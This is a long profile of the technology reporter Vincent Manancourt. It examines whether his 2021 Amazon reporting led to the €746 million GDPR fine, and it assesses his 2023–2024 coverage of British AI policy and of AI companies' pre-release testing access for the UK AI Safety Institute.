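# Vincent Manancourt: technology and policy reporter at Politico Europe, 2019–2024

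## Who is Vincent Manancourt, and how did his career run?

Vincent Manancourt is a former journalist who covered technology policy for Politico Europe, the European arm of the American political news organisation, from December 2019 to December 2024. He wrote first from Brussels, about data protection law, and then from London, about British technology policy and artificial intelligence. In December 2024 he moved to Milltown Partners, a communications and public policy firm. His profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists him as an associate director at the firm, and no later change of job is known.

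The outline of his career comes mostly from Talking Biz News, a website that records moves among business journalists. Such notices are short and usually draw on information from the journalist or employer, so they are good evidence for dates and job titles but weaker evidence for what any article achieved. The account of his articles rests largely on what other people wrote about them, because searches turned up none of them on Politico's own site.

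### Education and first jobs

Manancourt earned his baccalaureate at the European School of Luxembourg, a mathematics degree at the University of Edinburgh and a master's in international journalism at City University London. Mathematics is an unusual background for a reporter on law and regulation, and none of the published biographies explains why he moved into journalism.

*Manancourt joins Politico tech team* (Ahmed, 2019) lists his earlier work as an internship on special reports at the Financial Times, reporting for TechCityInsider, freelance editing and some experience at The Times. TechCityInsider was a small outlet about London's technology companies, and he covered London Technology Week for it, according to The Org. He also wrote for the Luxembourg Times, Luxembourg's main English-language newspaper, according to *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico* (Roush, 2023).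 The Org also lists the European Investment Bank and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal as previous employers, but gives no dates or duties for either. They may be among the "various internships" that the profile mentions.

Manancourt wrote about technology before he wrote about law. He covered law for as long as he later worked at Politico.

### Five years in the legal trade press

From September 2014 to November 2019, Manancourt worked for Law Business Research, a London publisher founded in 1996 that sells news and data to lawyers. He was senior features writer at Latin Lawyer, which covers the legal business in Latin America. Law Business Research's *Leadership Team* lists Latin Lawyer under the same editor in chief as GCR and GIR, which cover competition law and corporate investigations.

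According to Roush, Manancourt wrote in these years about the strategies of law firms, corruption among lawyers and international efforts to make tax affairs more transparent. Roush identifies his employer only as "a specialist legal publication", which was probably Latin Lawyer.

A specialist legal publication differs from a newspaper mainly in what its readers already know and what they have to do with the news. When a regulator fines a company for a data breach, a newspaper reader wants to know how much the company paid and what went wrong. A lawyer who must advise another company the next morning needs to know which provision the regulator relied on, how it calculated the fine, whether the company will appeal, and whether a regulator in another country has read the same provision differently. To answer these questions, a reporter has to read decisions and court filings in full and know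 the officials and lawyers who work on the cases. The audience is small, but its members or their firms will pay for a subscription because missing a ruling can lose them a client.

Global Data Review applied this model to the law of data. Manancourt became its deputy editor, and *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm* (Roush, 2024) calls him the "inaugural" one. In August 2023, several years after he had left, the publisher advertised for a reporter. The advertisement, *News Reporter* (Law Business Research, 2023), says that the title covers "the investigations, litigation and policymaking that affect data". Its examples range from investigations under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to the global overhaul of AI regulation. Reporters were to write daily news and longer analysis for subscribers worldwide, and to find stories in the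 courts. AI may have been a smaller part of the remit in 2019, since the advertisement appeared when governments around the world were drafting AI rules.

The GDPR came into force in May 2018, about a year and a half before Manancourt left, and national data protection authorities were still working through their first large cases. Few general reporters had followed those cases closely. Someone who had edited a trade title on the subject would already know the procedure and many of the people involved. Politico gave him the same subject, and Ahmed's notice of 3 December 2019 lists his job as technology reporter in Brussels, covering data protection. He has not explained the move in any published interview, so the link between the two jobs is an inference, but their order and subject matter make it an easy one.

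### Politico Europe and its two kinds of reader

Politico Europe launched in April 2015 as a joint venture between the American Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer. In August 2021, while Manancourt was working in Brussels, Axel Springer agreed to buy all of Politico. Politico Europe's *About Us*, as archived in June 2022, describes the outlet as a subsidiary of Axel Springer based in Brussels, with other offices in London, Berlin and Paris.

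Anyone can read Politico Europe's articles on its open website, and its daily Playbook newsletters, such as Brussels Playbook and London Playbook, serve a broad political audience. Politico Pro is a paid service for people who follow policy for a living. Turvill (2015), in *Politico introduces paid-for 'professional' subscription services to Europe five months after launch*, reported that it arrived in Europe in September 2015, modelled on an American service that had begun in 2011. The European version first covered energy, technology and health care. According to FIPP's *Politico introduces subscription model in Europe*, it was meant for organisations with "a direct stake" in EU policy on those subjects, and subscribers received early morning newsletters and news alerts that they could adjust to their own interests.

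Fortune (2021) called Pro, the paid service, Politico's "biggest cash cow" and said its customers were lobbyists and political staffers. Pro started smaller in Europe. *Politico Europe aims to become the continent's 'ESPN for politics'*, a profile from the service's early period, put Pro at 28 per cent of the European edition's revenue, with the rest coming from advertising and events. Some Pro material later "makes it over the wall" to free readers, mostly through the Playbook newsletter, according to the same profile.

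Under this arrangement, a story on Manancourt's beat could go out early to subscribers whose money or legislation it could affect, and a version could reach the public later. His free articles are only part of what he wrote, because much of a Pro reporter's daily output goes only to subscribers and is hard to find after the day it is published.

He spent a little over three years in Brussels, during which he published an investigation of data security at Amazon. Roush credits it with contributing to a record fine of €746 million. In 2022 he spoke at the European Data Protection Congress of the IAPP, the professional association for people who work in privacy. IAPP's *Vincent Manancourt* gives the session's title as "Is the Press the (Best) GDPR Enforcer?" On 22 November 2022 he also spoke at an online meeting of the association's Helsinki chapter about what to expect in the year ahead. These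 invitations are evidence of his standing in the field.

### London and Morning Technology

On 6 February 2023 Roush reported that Manancourt had moved back to London as senior technology reporter to lead Politico's expanded British technology coverage. Roush later summarized his subject as Britain's place in the global debate on technology policy after Brexit. This was broader than data protection and included online safety, semiconductors, competition between countries for technology companies and, increasingly, AI.

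Part of Manancourt's job was writing for Morning Technology UK, a newsletter for Pro subscribers. One complete edition, from Tuesday 6 February 2024, is publicly available. *Rishi bides his time on AI* (Manancourt, Bristow and Clarke, 2024) led on the British government's plans for regulating AI, which were due out later that day. (Rishi is Rishi Sunak, then prime minister.) Before the government had published the full text, subscribers could read the newsletter's assessment that little had changed in the ten months since the white paper, the document that sets out the government's proposals. Ministers had moved closer to the idea of binding rules for the most advanced systems, but had set no test or threshold that would trigger legislation.

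The writing is informal and compressed, and it mixes news with judgement, which newspaper reports normally avoid. Manancourt and his co-authors pointed out that as many as 90 regulators would be bidding for a £10 million fund to help them prepare for AI, and that it might look like "pocket money" by the time it arrived. An equal split among 90 would come to about £111,000 each. They quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, who warned that delay could leave the country "powerless" to prevent the risks. But they also wrote that waiting might not be the worst course, since the EU now had to put its new AI law into practice and had a doubtful record of enforcing the laws it already had. Their example was the GDPR, which Manancourt used to cover.

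Below the lead, the edition lists the day's business in Parliament, including a 2.30 p.m. appearance by the technology secretary before a House of Lords committee. It reports rumours that a proposed review of social media harms to children was making no progress. It also has a section on people changing jobs and lists vacancies for a public policy manager at the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, a government affairs manager at Vodafone (whose planned merger with Three was under scrutiny at the time), and an associate in the technology practice of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The vacancies are a fair guide to the readership, which is made up of people who deal with government on behalf of companies or advise those who do.

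This edition shows that Manancourt had to produce copy before breakfast for expert readers, and that many of the items were only a few lines long. Three people signed it, so no particular sentence can safely be attributed to him, and one edition cannot show how the newsletter did over two years.

### Milltown Partners

*Politico senior tech reporter Manancourt departing*, a notice by Roush, was the first public sign that he was leaving, and it mentioned only "a new opportunity". A second notice, on 12 December 2024, named Milltown Partners. Both included nearly identical short biographies of him.

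Milltown Partners advises companies and prominent individuals on their reputation and their dealings with government. It says its clients are technology companies, global investors, well-known brands, sports franchises and influential individuals. Its services range from crisis advice and publicity for stock market listings to "navigating public policy and regulatory debates to protect and grow businesses". Its employees own the firm through a trust. The firm says it has more than 180 staff in London, Brussels, Dublin, San Francisco, New York and Washington, according to its entry in Best in Brussels' directory of public affairs consultancies, *Milltown Partners* (2026).

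The Brussels office opened in 2023. According to its directory entry, staff track policy for clients, advise them on how to shape it, run polls and focus groups, and approach officials and politicians in the EU institutions and the member states' missions to the EU. The office's named clients are CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, along with Dropbox, Indeed, Lyft, Mozilla and Trustpilot.

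Ireland's official lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, records the same kind of work more concretely. Its *Milltown Partners Group Limited (Milltown Partners)* (2023) dates the firm's registration to 27 February 2023 and gives public relations as its main activity. In one return, the firm declared sending between six and ten emails on behalf of Intuit, an American software company, to request meetings with officials. The register lists two meetings that took place, one with an assistant secretary in the Irish prime minister's department and one with a member of parliament. Another return covers meetings that the firm arranged for Intuit about the use of AI by small and medium-sized Irish businesses. Milltown Partners is therefore a lobbying firm in the ordinary sense, though it also does other work.

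Policy specialists commonly take this route. The firm says its policy staff have come from governments, European institutions, law firms and companies such as Google, Facebook and Uber. One of Manancourt's colleagues in its technology policy and research practice had earlier advised British ministers on reforming data protection law, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Isabelle De Pauw*. Manancourt had covered similar subjects at Global Data Review and then for Politico in Brussels. The directory entry and the Irish registration list other people as the firm's contacts, and The Org's profile gives his title but no clients.

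## What did he report on data protection, and did it lead to Amazon's record fine?

Roush wrote that Manancourt's 2021 investigation of data security at Amazon "contributed to" the €746 million fine. Whether that is true depends on who can fine a company like Amazon under the GDPR and on what this fine was for.

### One lead authority for each company

Each EU member state's own data protection authority, rather than a central EU body, fines companies under the GDPR. When a company operates in several member states, the authority in the country where it has its main EU base takes the lead, under a system known as the one-stop shop. A French customer can complain about Amazon to the French authority, the CNIL, but the case then goes to the Luxembourg authority, the CNPD, because Amazon has its EU headquarters there. The CNPD investigates, drafts a decision, asks its counterparts in the other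 member states for their opinions, and adopts the final version.

Many American technology companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland, and a few, including Amazon, chose Luxembourg, so two small countries police much of the industry. *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026), an article on the digital marketing news site PPC Land, puts average fines at €475 million a year in Ireland and €124 million in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg figure is almost exactly the Amazon fine spread over six years. Anyone who covered the GDPR from Brussels had to follow both countries closely. Manancourt already knew Luxembourg, as he is a dual Luxembourg-British national, according to Roush, and grew up partly there.

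The arrangement is slow, and complainants resent it. La Quadrature du Net, the French digital rights group behind the Amazon case, protested in *Amazon Fined 746 Million Euros Following Our Collective Legal Action* (2021) that the Irish authority had not closed any of the group's four cases against Facebook, Apple, Microsoft and Google in three years. Long waits are still normal. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions about its drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French authority, CNIL, traces that case to a complaint CNIL received in 2020. The Uber fine is also larger than Amazon's, which was a record at the time.

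### The Amazon investigation

Politico published Manancourt's article on Amazon's data security on 24 February 2021. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced long extracts under the heading *Whistleblowers sound alarm over Amazon user data security* (Manancourt, 2021). His sources were three former senior information security employees, one based in the EU and two in the United States. They told him that they had repeatedly tried to warn Amazon's leadership in Seattle, and that the company had sidelined them, dismissed them or pushed them out, which they saw as retaliation. They said Amazon put growth ahead of both customers' security and compliance with the rules meant to protect it.

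The most concrete allegation in IAPP's *Tech company's ex-employees make claims of insufficient data security practices* (2021), a summary for privacy professionals, is that Amazon did not have a good grasp of what data it held, where it kept the data or who could access it. A security team cannot protect records it does not know about, or notice when the wrong person opens them. Dissent (2021), in *'Millions of people's data is at risk'*, quoted the opening lines of Manancourt's article, which said the data included order histories, credit card details and health information. The article warned of "potential breaches, theft and exploitation". In the published extracts, nobody alleges a particular breach.

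Amazon called the claims "inaccurate, unsubstantiated and dated". Its spokesman said the company had comprehensive security policies, audited its services regularly and had "zero tolerance" for employees who broke the rules. The reply does not answer any specific allegation. But "dated" is a fair criticism of claims by former employees, who can describe a company only as it was when they left. All three also resented how they had left or lost influence, which gives them a motive to exaggerate, though their resentment is also what one would expect if their story were true.

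Better evidence came nine months later, in November 2021, when Will Evans of Reveal, the newsroom of the Center for Investigative Reporting, published an investigation of the same subject with Wired. Evans had internal communications going back to 2015. In a 2021 Marketplace interview, *How safe is your data when you shop online?*, he described memos from 2017 and 2018 in which security chiefs warned senior executives that they did not know where all the data was. The memos closely match what Manancourt's sources had alleged, and they were written at the time, so no later grievance could have shaped them.

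Evans also found actual abuse. Customer service staff had told him of colleagues who looked up former partners and celebrities, and some sellers on Amazon's marketplace bribed employees for inside data that helped them sabotage competitors. His work makes the central claim of the Politico article much more credible for the years up to 2018. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's security in February 2021, when the company said the problems were old.

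### What the fine was for

The case that ended in the fine began on 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR took effect, when La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL on behalf of about 10,000 people about how Amazon targeted advertising at its users. Tribunal administratif (2021), a December order from Luxembourg's administrative court of first instance, sets out what followed. The CNPD opened its investigation on 5 April 2019, eight months before Manancourt joined Politico. It told its lead investigator to look in particular at the legal basis for Amazon's processing and its use of cookies. He sent Amazon a formal list of objections on 25 June 2020, Amazon answered in August, and the CNPD's decision-making panel heard the company on 10 November.

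Manancourt's article appeared three and a half months after that hearing. The panel adopted its decision on 15 July 2021.

The court order lists the provisions that the CNPD found Amazon had broken. The main one is Article 6(1), which requires a company to have a valid legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is the person's consent. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", which requires no consent but applies only if the processing is necessary for those interests and the person's rights do not outweigh them. Amazon relied on legitimate interests to show people advertising based on what they had looked at and bought, and the CNPD ruled that it could not. The other breaches concerned what Amazon told users about this processing (Articles 12 to 14), their rights to see, correct and delete their data (Articles 15 to 17) and their right to object (Article 21). The list does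 not include Article 32, the GDPR's rule on data security.

Amazon said that there had been "no data breach" and that no customer data had reached a third party, Engadget's *Amazon handed record $888 million fine from EU data privacy watchdog* reported. La Quadrature du Net agreed, saying that its complaint attacked the system of targeted advertising itself, "not merely occasional security breaches". Manancourt also covered the fine for Politico, in an article with his colleague Laura Kayali that quoted an Amazon spokesperson saying the decision was about "how we show customers relevant advertising".

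Outsiders could not easily check any of this in the summer of 2021. CNPD's *Decision regarding Amazon Europe Core S.à r.l* (2021) explained that Luxembourg law bound the regulator to secrecy about individual cases and barred it from publishing a decision while an appeal was possible. Amazon itself disclosed the fine in its quarterly results. A reader who remembered a February article about Amazon's careless handling of data and then saw a July headline about a record privacy fine could easily have connected the two.

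### Could the article still have contributed?

The allegations partly overlap with the breaches. A company that does not know where its data is will struggle to show people everything it holds on them, or to delete it all when they ask, and the fine covered both rights. But the CNPD dealt with them as part of its case on advertising, which it had put to Amazon before the article came out.

It is a little more plausible that Manancourt's reporting affected the size of the fine. The law firm Hunton noted in *Luxembourg DPA Fines Amazon 756 Million Euros for GDPR Violations* that the final amount was substantially higher than the one in a draft decision that the press had reported earlier. (The 756 in the title is an error; the text has 746.) Authorities across the EU could comment between the draft and the final version. Amazon asked to see their comments, and the CNPD refused. An official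 may have read Politico and argued for a tougher penalty, but nobody has produced any evidence of this.

The CNPD would also have had trouble using the allegations. An appeal court later struck out its finding under Article 21 because the investigator had never put that breach to Amazon as a separate charge, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon no longer has to pay its €746M GDPR fine* (2026). A security finding added after February 2021, based on a news report, would have had the same defect. In its decision, the CNPD also accepted that the breaches were not intentional and that Amazon had assessed its legal position in good faith. A regulator influenced by reports of executives ignoring their own security staff would probably have been harsher, but these remarks concern advertising and so prove little about security.

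The public record therefore does not support Roush's statement. The complaint, the investigation and the formal objections all came before the article, and the fine punished a different practice. Roush gives no source for the claim, which may have come from Manancourt or Politico. Manancourt's article was worthwhile regardless of the fine, because it got three insiders on the record about a weakness that Amazon's own memos, as Evans reported them, later confirmed.

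Manancourt spoke on a 2022 IAPP panel titled "Is the Press the (Best) GDPR Enforcer?", but the IAPP's speaker page doesn't include what he said, so his answer is unknown. In the Amazon case, an advocacy group started the process and a regulator completed it.

### The fine in the courts

Amazon appealed on 15 October 2021 and two weeks later asked the court to suspend the orders that came with the fine. These required it to change its advertising practices within six months or pay €746,000 a day for any delay. Amazon argued that moving from legitimate interests to consent would take tens of thousands of hours of engineering work and that it could not afford to reverse the change if it later won. In December the court's president suspended the orders. The court rejected the main appeal and upheld the fine on 18 March 2025, as CNPD (2025) reported. Amazon appealed again in April.

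By then, the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the last word on EU law, had ruled in two other cases in December 2023 that a regulator may fine a company under the GDPR only if the company broke the law intentionally or negligently. A company is negligent if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct was unlawful. The CNPD had treated fault as a factor in the size of a fine and had never established it as a condition for imposing one. Because the court's interpretation of a law applies from the date the law took effect, the requirement covered the CNPD's decision, even though it was made more than two years before the rulings.

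On 12 March 2026 Luxembourg's higher administrative court annulled the decision. The lack of any finding on fault was enough reason by itself. Foo (2026) reported in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* that the judges also objected that the CNPD had imposed the fine almost automatically, without considering whether a reprimand or some other measure would do.

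Most of the CNPD's findings against Amazon survived. The court agreed that the company had no valid legal basis for its targeted advertising and had informed its users poorly. By the hearing in January 2026, Amazon had switched to asking for consent, and both sides told the court that it now complied, according to Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026). Amazon had argued for years that consent was not a real alternative, but it did not claim that the switch had made its advertising less effective. The court concluded that relying on legitimate interests could therefore hardly have been necessary. The regulator said that its main action had "borne fruit" (CNPD, 2026), which is accurate about the advertising but generous as a reading of a judgment that cancelled its largest fine.

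Amazon owes nothing for now, and the CNPD has to decide again whether to fine it. Much will depend on how clear the law was in 2019. Amazon told Paperjam that the GDPR was "an ambiguous new privacy law" and that the company had acted in good faith without clear guidance. This is in effect a defence against a charge of negligence. Evidence that managers dismissed internal warnings could matter to such a charge, but the warnings Manancourt is known to have reported were mainly about security, and the CNPD has to show negligence over advertising.

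Tine Larsen, the CNPD's president, confirmed on 27 August 2026 that the CNPD was preparing a new decision with the other 26 EU authorities. It was working on the question of fault and what penalty would be proportionate. According to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026), it was too early to know when the decision would come or what it would be.

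## How did he come to cover AI, and has that reporting held up?

Manancourt took over Politico's British technology coverage in February 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI soon filled much of the beat. Until then, British ministers had told existing regulators to regulate the uses of AI lightly, and not the technology itself. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) write that ChatGPT strengthened fears that this approach was not enough. During 2023 the government set up a team to study the most advanced models and called an international summit on their risks.

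### Four stories from 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Manancourt reported Yoshua Bengio's criticism of a proposed carve-out for foundation models in the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which companies build their products. The carve-out would have exempted developers of the most capable systems from much of the law. Bengio had his own part in the debate, since the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had named him chair of an international scientific report on AI risk at the start of that month. The full exemption failed, though nothing connects that outcome to Manancourt's article. In their newsletter of February 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that the EU's rules put more transparency and reporting obligations on developers of advanced AI.

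In the same month he wrote about a government unit meant to replace civil service jobs with AI. The story was about the state using AI, while most of his work was about the state as a regulator. It reported the government's aim, but the unit was too new for the article to show whether any jobs had been replaced.

In March 2024, he and several colleagues wrote a longer piece about the global contest over who makes the rules for AI. That contest had been visible at the summit. *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (Perrigo, 2023) described how Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, came to London during the event and announced an American safety institute, which threatened to overshadow the British one. The foreign secretary replied that the work was about "sharing" and not "hoarding". Britain entered the contest in a weak position because, as Ritchie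 and colleagues point out, it has neither America's direct influence over the companies nor the EU's power to shape a large market. As with the newsletter, nobody outside Politico can tell which parts of the March article were Manancourt's.

His history of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, came out in December 2024, the month he left Politico. AISI began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with about £100 million in funding, and became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and AISI in November. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair in June 2023, the department responsible for it employed one AI researcher. AISI had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and more than 30 by May. It has no power to regulate, so it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

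Manancourt had followed the institute closely before he wrote its history, and did not always adopt its framing. On 5 February 2024 it published a progress report that opened with two senior appointments, Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind and the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield, and covered two departures much further down. The next morning's newsletter made the departures one of its three headline items, reporting that AISI had lost "two of its most high-profile hires", David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, after less than six months. The newsletter also said that, according to AISI, the institute had started testing advanced systems before release. Within three months, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not let AISI do this testing.

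### What did the companies agree to at Bletchley?

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU signed a general declaration about the risks of AI. The later dispute is about the second day, when a smaller group of governments and companies met to discuss testing.

Afterwards Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and companies to test new models together "before they are released". Until then, he said, only the companies that built the models had tested them. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

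That access went back to June 2023, when Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. Perrigo noted that Sunak did not explain whether or how the November agreement differed from the June one. Sunak also did not say what access meant in practice. Testers might receive a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that make up the model), or they might only be able to send it questions through an interface and read the answers.

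The text the participants approved is much weaker than the speech. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments and ten named companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind separately) "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. They agreed that tests should take place both before and after release, but no company promises to hand over a model, and the text sets no date, form of access or procedure. It also gives each government a role in external testing of models "developed within their countries". An American company could read this to mean that it should deal mainly with the American government, although the text also preserves the responsibilities of countries where a model is in use.

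The UK government's press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), called the result a "historic agreement" and quoted two company heads in support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was "excited" about the new institute and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither promised to give it access to a model.

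Later accounts disagree on who had made a promise. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before and after release. The Ada Lovelace Institute later counted four (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) and dated their commitment to before the summit. These counts would be easy to reconcile if there were a signed document to check them against.

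### The report of April 2024

On 26 April 2024 Politico published an article headed "Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball." *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) cites Manancourt as the article's only author. Reference lists sometimes drop co-authors, so this confirms only that he wrote or co-wrote it.

The accounts of its contents are second-hand. The fullest appeared in the AI Safety Newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. According to the newsletter's summary, London-based Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without letting AISI test it first. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult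 to implement". Meta argued that as an American company it should answer to American rules. People at other developers worried that testing could leak trade secrets or delay a launch.

Extracts that readers posted in online discussions are more qualified than this summary. They attribute the claim about OpenAI and Meta, which concerned models the two companies were about to release, to four people close to the matter. Anthropic had "yet to" allow such testing, but Clark also said it was working with AISI on how the tests might be done. The article, as quoted, therefore described a negotiation that was going badly, while the newsletter said the companies had "all failed".

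Both organisations that took up the report used it to argue for legislation. The Center for AI Safety called it a "strong signal" that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, and concluded that governments should make the commitments binding. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published three weeks after the article, cited "recent reporting" that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access AISI had requested. The institute wanted Parliament to give AISI the power to demand models and training data, and to block a release that looked too dangerous. It compared this to medicines regulation, under which a company cannot sell a drug until a regulator has approved it.

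The Ada Lovelace Institute based its case on both Politico's April report and its own interviews with dozens of people who worked on or studied AI testing. Its researchers found problems that full cooperation from the companies would not solve. A developer can change a model after the test, so the public version may behave differently from the one AISI saw. Testers usually work through an interface and cannot inspect the training data. Testing a model in isolation also reveals little about the safety of a product built on it. These arguments would hold even if the April report were wrong, but the Center for AI Safety's conclusion would lose most of its support, because it rested on the companies having broken their word.

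### Did the companies break a promise?

Readers of the AI Safety Newsletter soon asked where anyone had written the promise down. One suspected that the story had been exaggerated as people repeated it, and another thought the informal agreement might have been only the session on testing at Bletchley. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had probably given some kind of verbal agreement and then broken its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of violating specific written commitments. The writer then revised the opening of the piece to describe the evidence more clearly.

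The evidence supports saying that AISI was not getting what the prime minister had announced, and that the companies had let the announcement stand for six months. It is not strong enough to say that they broke a commitment. Sunak had a political interest in making the agreement sound firm, and the published statement does not bind any company. But AISI's own chair repeated in February that the companies had agreed to testing before release, and they must have known that British officials believed this. When Politico asked for comment, the companies explained why testing was difficult or why Britain was the wrong tester, and none seems to have denied that there was an agreement.

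### Was the report accurate about access?

A commenter in one online discussion wrote that people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic had privately called the Politico article "very wrong", and that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models before release. The commenter could not say more because information about unreleased models is secret. Readers cannot check this anonymous, secondhand claim. Politico's sources were also anonymous, but there were four of them, a reporter had spoken to them, and an Anthropic executive had discussed the problem on the record.

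There is some independent support for the commenter. In February Hogarth had written that AISI had started testing "models from leading AI companies", in the plural but without names. *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, by the trade association techUK, describes AISI starting tests for "companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind". If techUK was right about Anthropic, the Politico report was wrong or at least incomplete. But techUK was summarising Hogarth's report, which does not name either company as having supplied a model, and it may have taken the names from the list of Bletchley attendees.

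The AI Safety Institute (AISI) gave its own account in its *Fourth progress report* on 20 May 2024, less than a month after the article. In it, Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-release testing and promised more detail later, but did not mention Politico. The report gives one completed case, "a frontier model" that AISI had tested before its release, without naming the developer. The results AISI published that day came from models that were already public.

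AISI's statement fits the Politico report fairly well and is hardly a denial. If only Google DeepMind had given access, one would expect AISI to have tested one model before release, and "engagement" is vague enough to include companies that were still negotiating. But the statement does not confirm the report, since AISI may have been testing other models that it could not yet mention.

Access then improved quickly. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues wrote that the British and American institutes had secured private access to the latest models before release. They cited Anthropic's launch of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21 June, eight weeks after the Politico article, and an agreement that the American institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. An undated post from AISI, written after it had begun to arrange joint tests with the Americans, mentions "several" pre-release tests. Preparations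 for the June launch may already have been under way in April. If so, Manancourt's sources could have been telling the truth about models that had come out, and the commenter's about one that had not. This is a guess, but it would explain why people close to AISI disagreed so sharply.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1

The arrangement remained unstable. In March 2025 Google DeepMind, the only company Politico had reported as cooperating, released Gemini 2.5 Pro. AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, received the model only after its release. Google also published no safety document at launch, although at the Seoul summit in May 2024 it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It published a six-page document three weeks later and a longer one in June.

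That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay a "troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that outside testers, including AISI, checked its models and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". It did not say when AISI had tested the model. The company had called the March version a "preview", so it could argue that the real release came later. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, and to publish the names of outside testers with exact dates.

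On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model beforehand, while giving access to comparable American organisations. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when ITPro published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising the company and pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

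Observers disagreed about what the decision meant, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* collected several reactions. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more refusals, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the case a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded, as the Ada Lovelace Institute had in 2024, that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". TNW left open whether this was a policy or a single exception, and suggested that what Anthropic did with its next frontier model would settle the question.

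Under a voluntary system, a developer decides at each launch whether to cooperate, so what it did last time is a poor guide to what it will do next. Google DeepMind reportedly cooperated in 2024 and then held back a major model in 2025. Anthropic reportedly moved in the other direction and later reversed. AISI can do valuable work when it gets access. In April 2026 it found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But AISI cannot require developers to give it access. The Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised rules for the most advanced models, but had not made them when Ritchie and colleagues published their history a year later.

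The later cases support the general worry behind the April 2024 article, that AISI depended on the companies' goodwill. They don't show whether its specific claim was true, because they involve different models and, in Anthropic's case, a very different political climate. Some of the coverage contradicts that claim. ITPro described Mythos 5.1 as the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, which cannot be right if Politico was right about Claude 3. According to TNW, the Financial Times went further and called it the first major model from any company that AISI had not received before launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample to that, so the newspaper's account of earlier launches is weak evidence against Manancourt. A dated list of the models AISI had tested by 26 April 2024 would settle the matter, but AISI's progress reports from that spring do not contain one.
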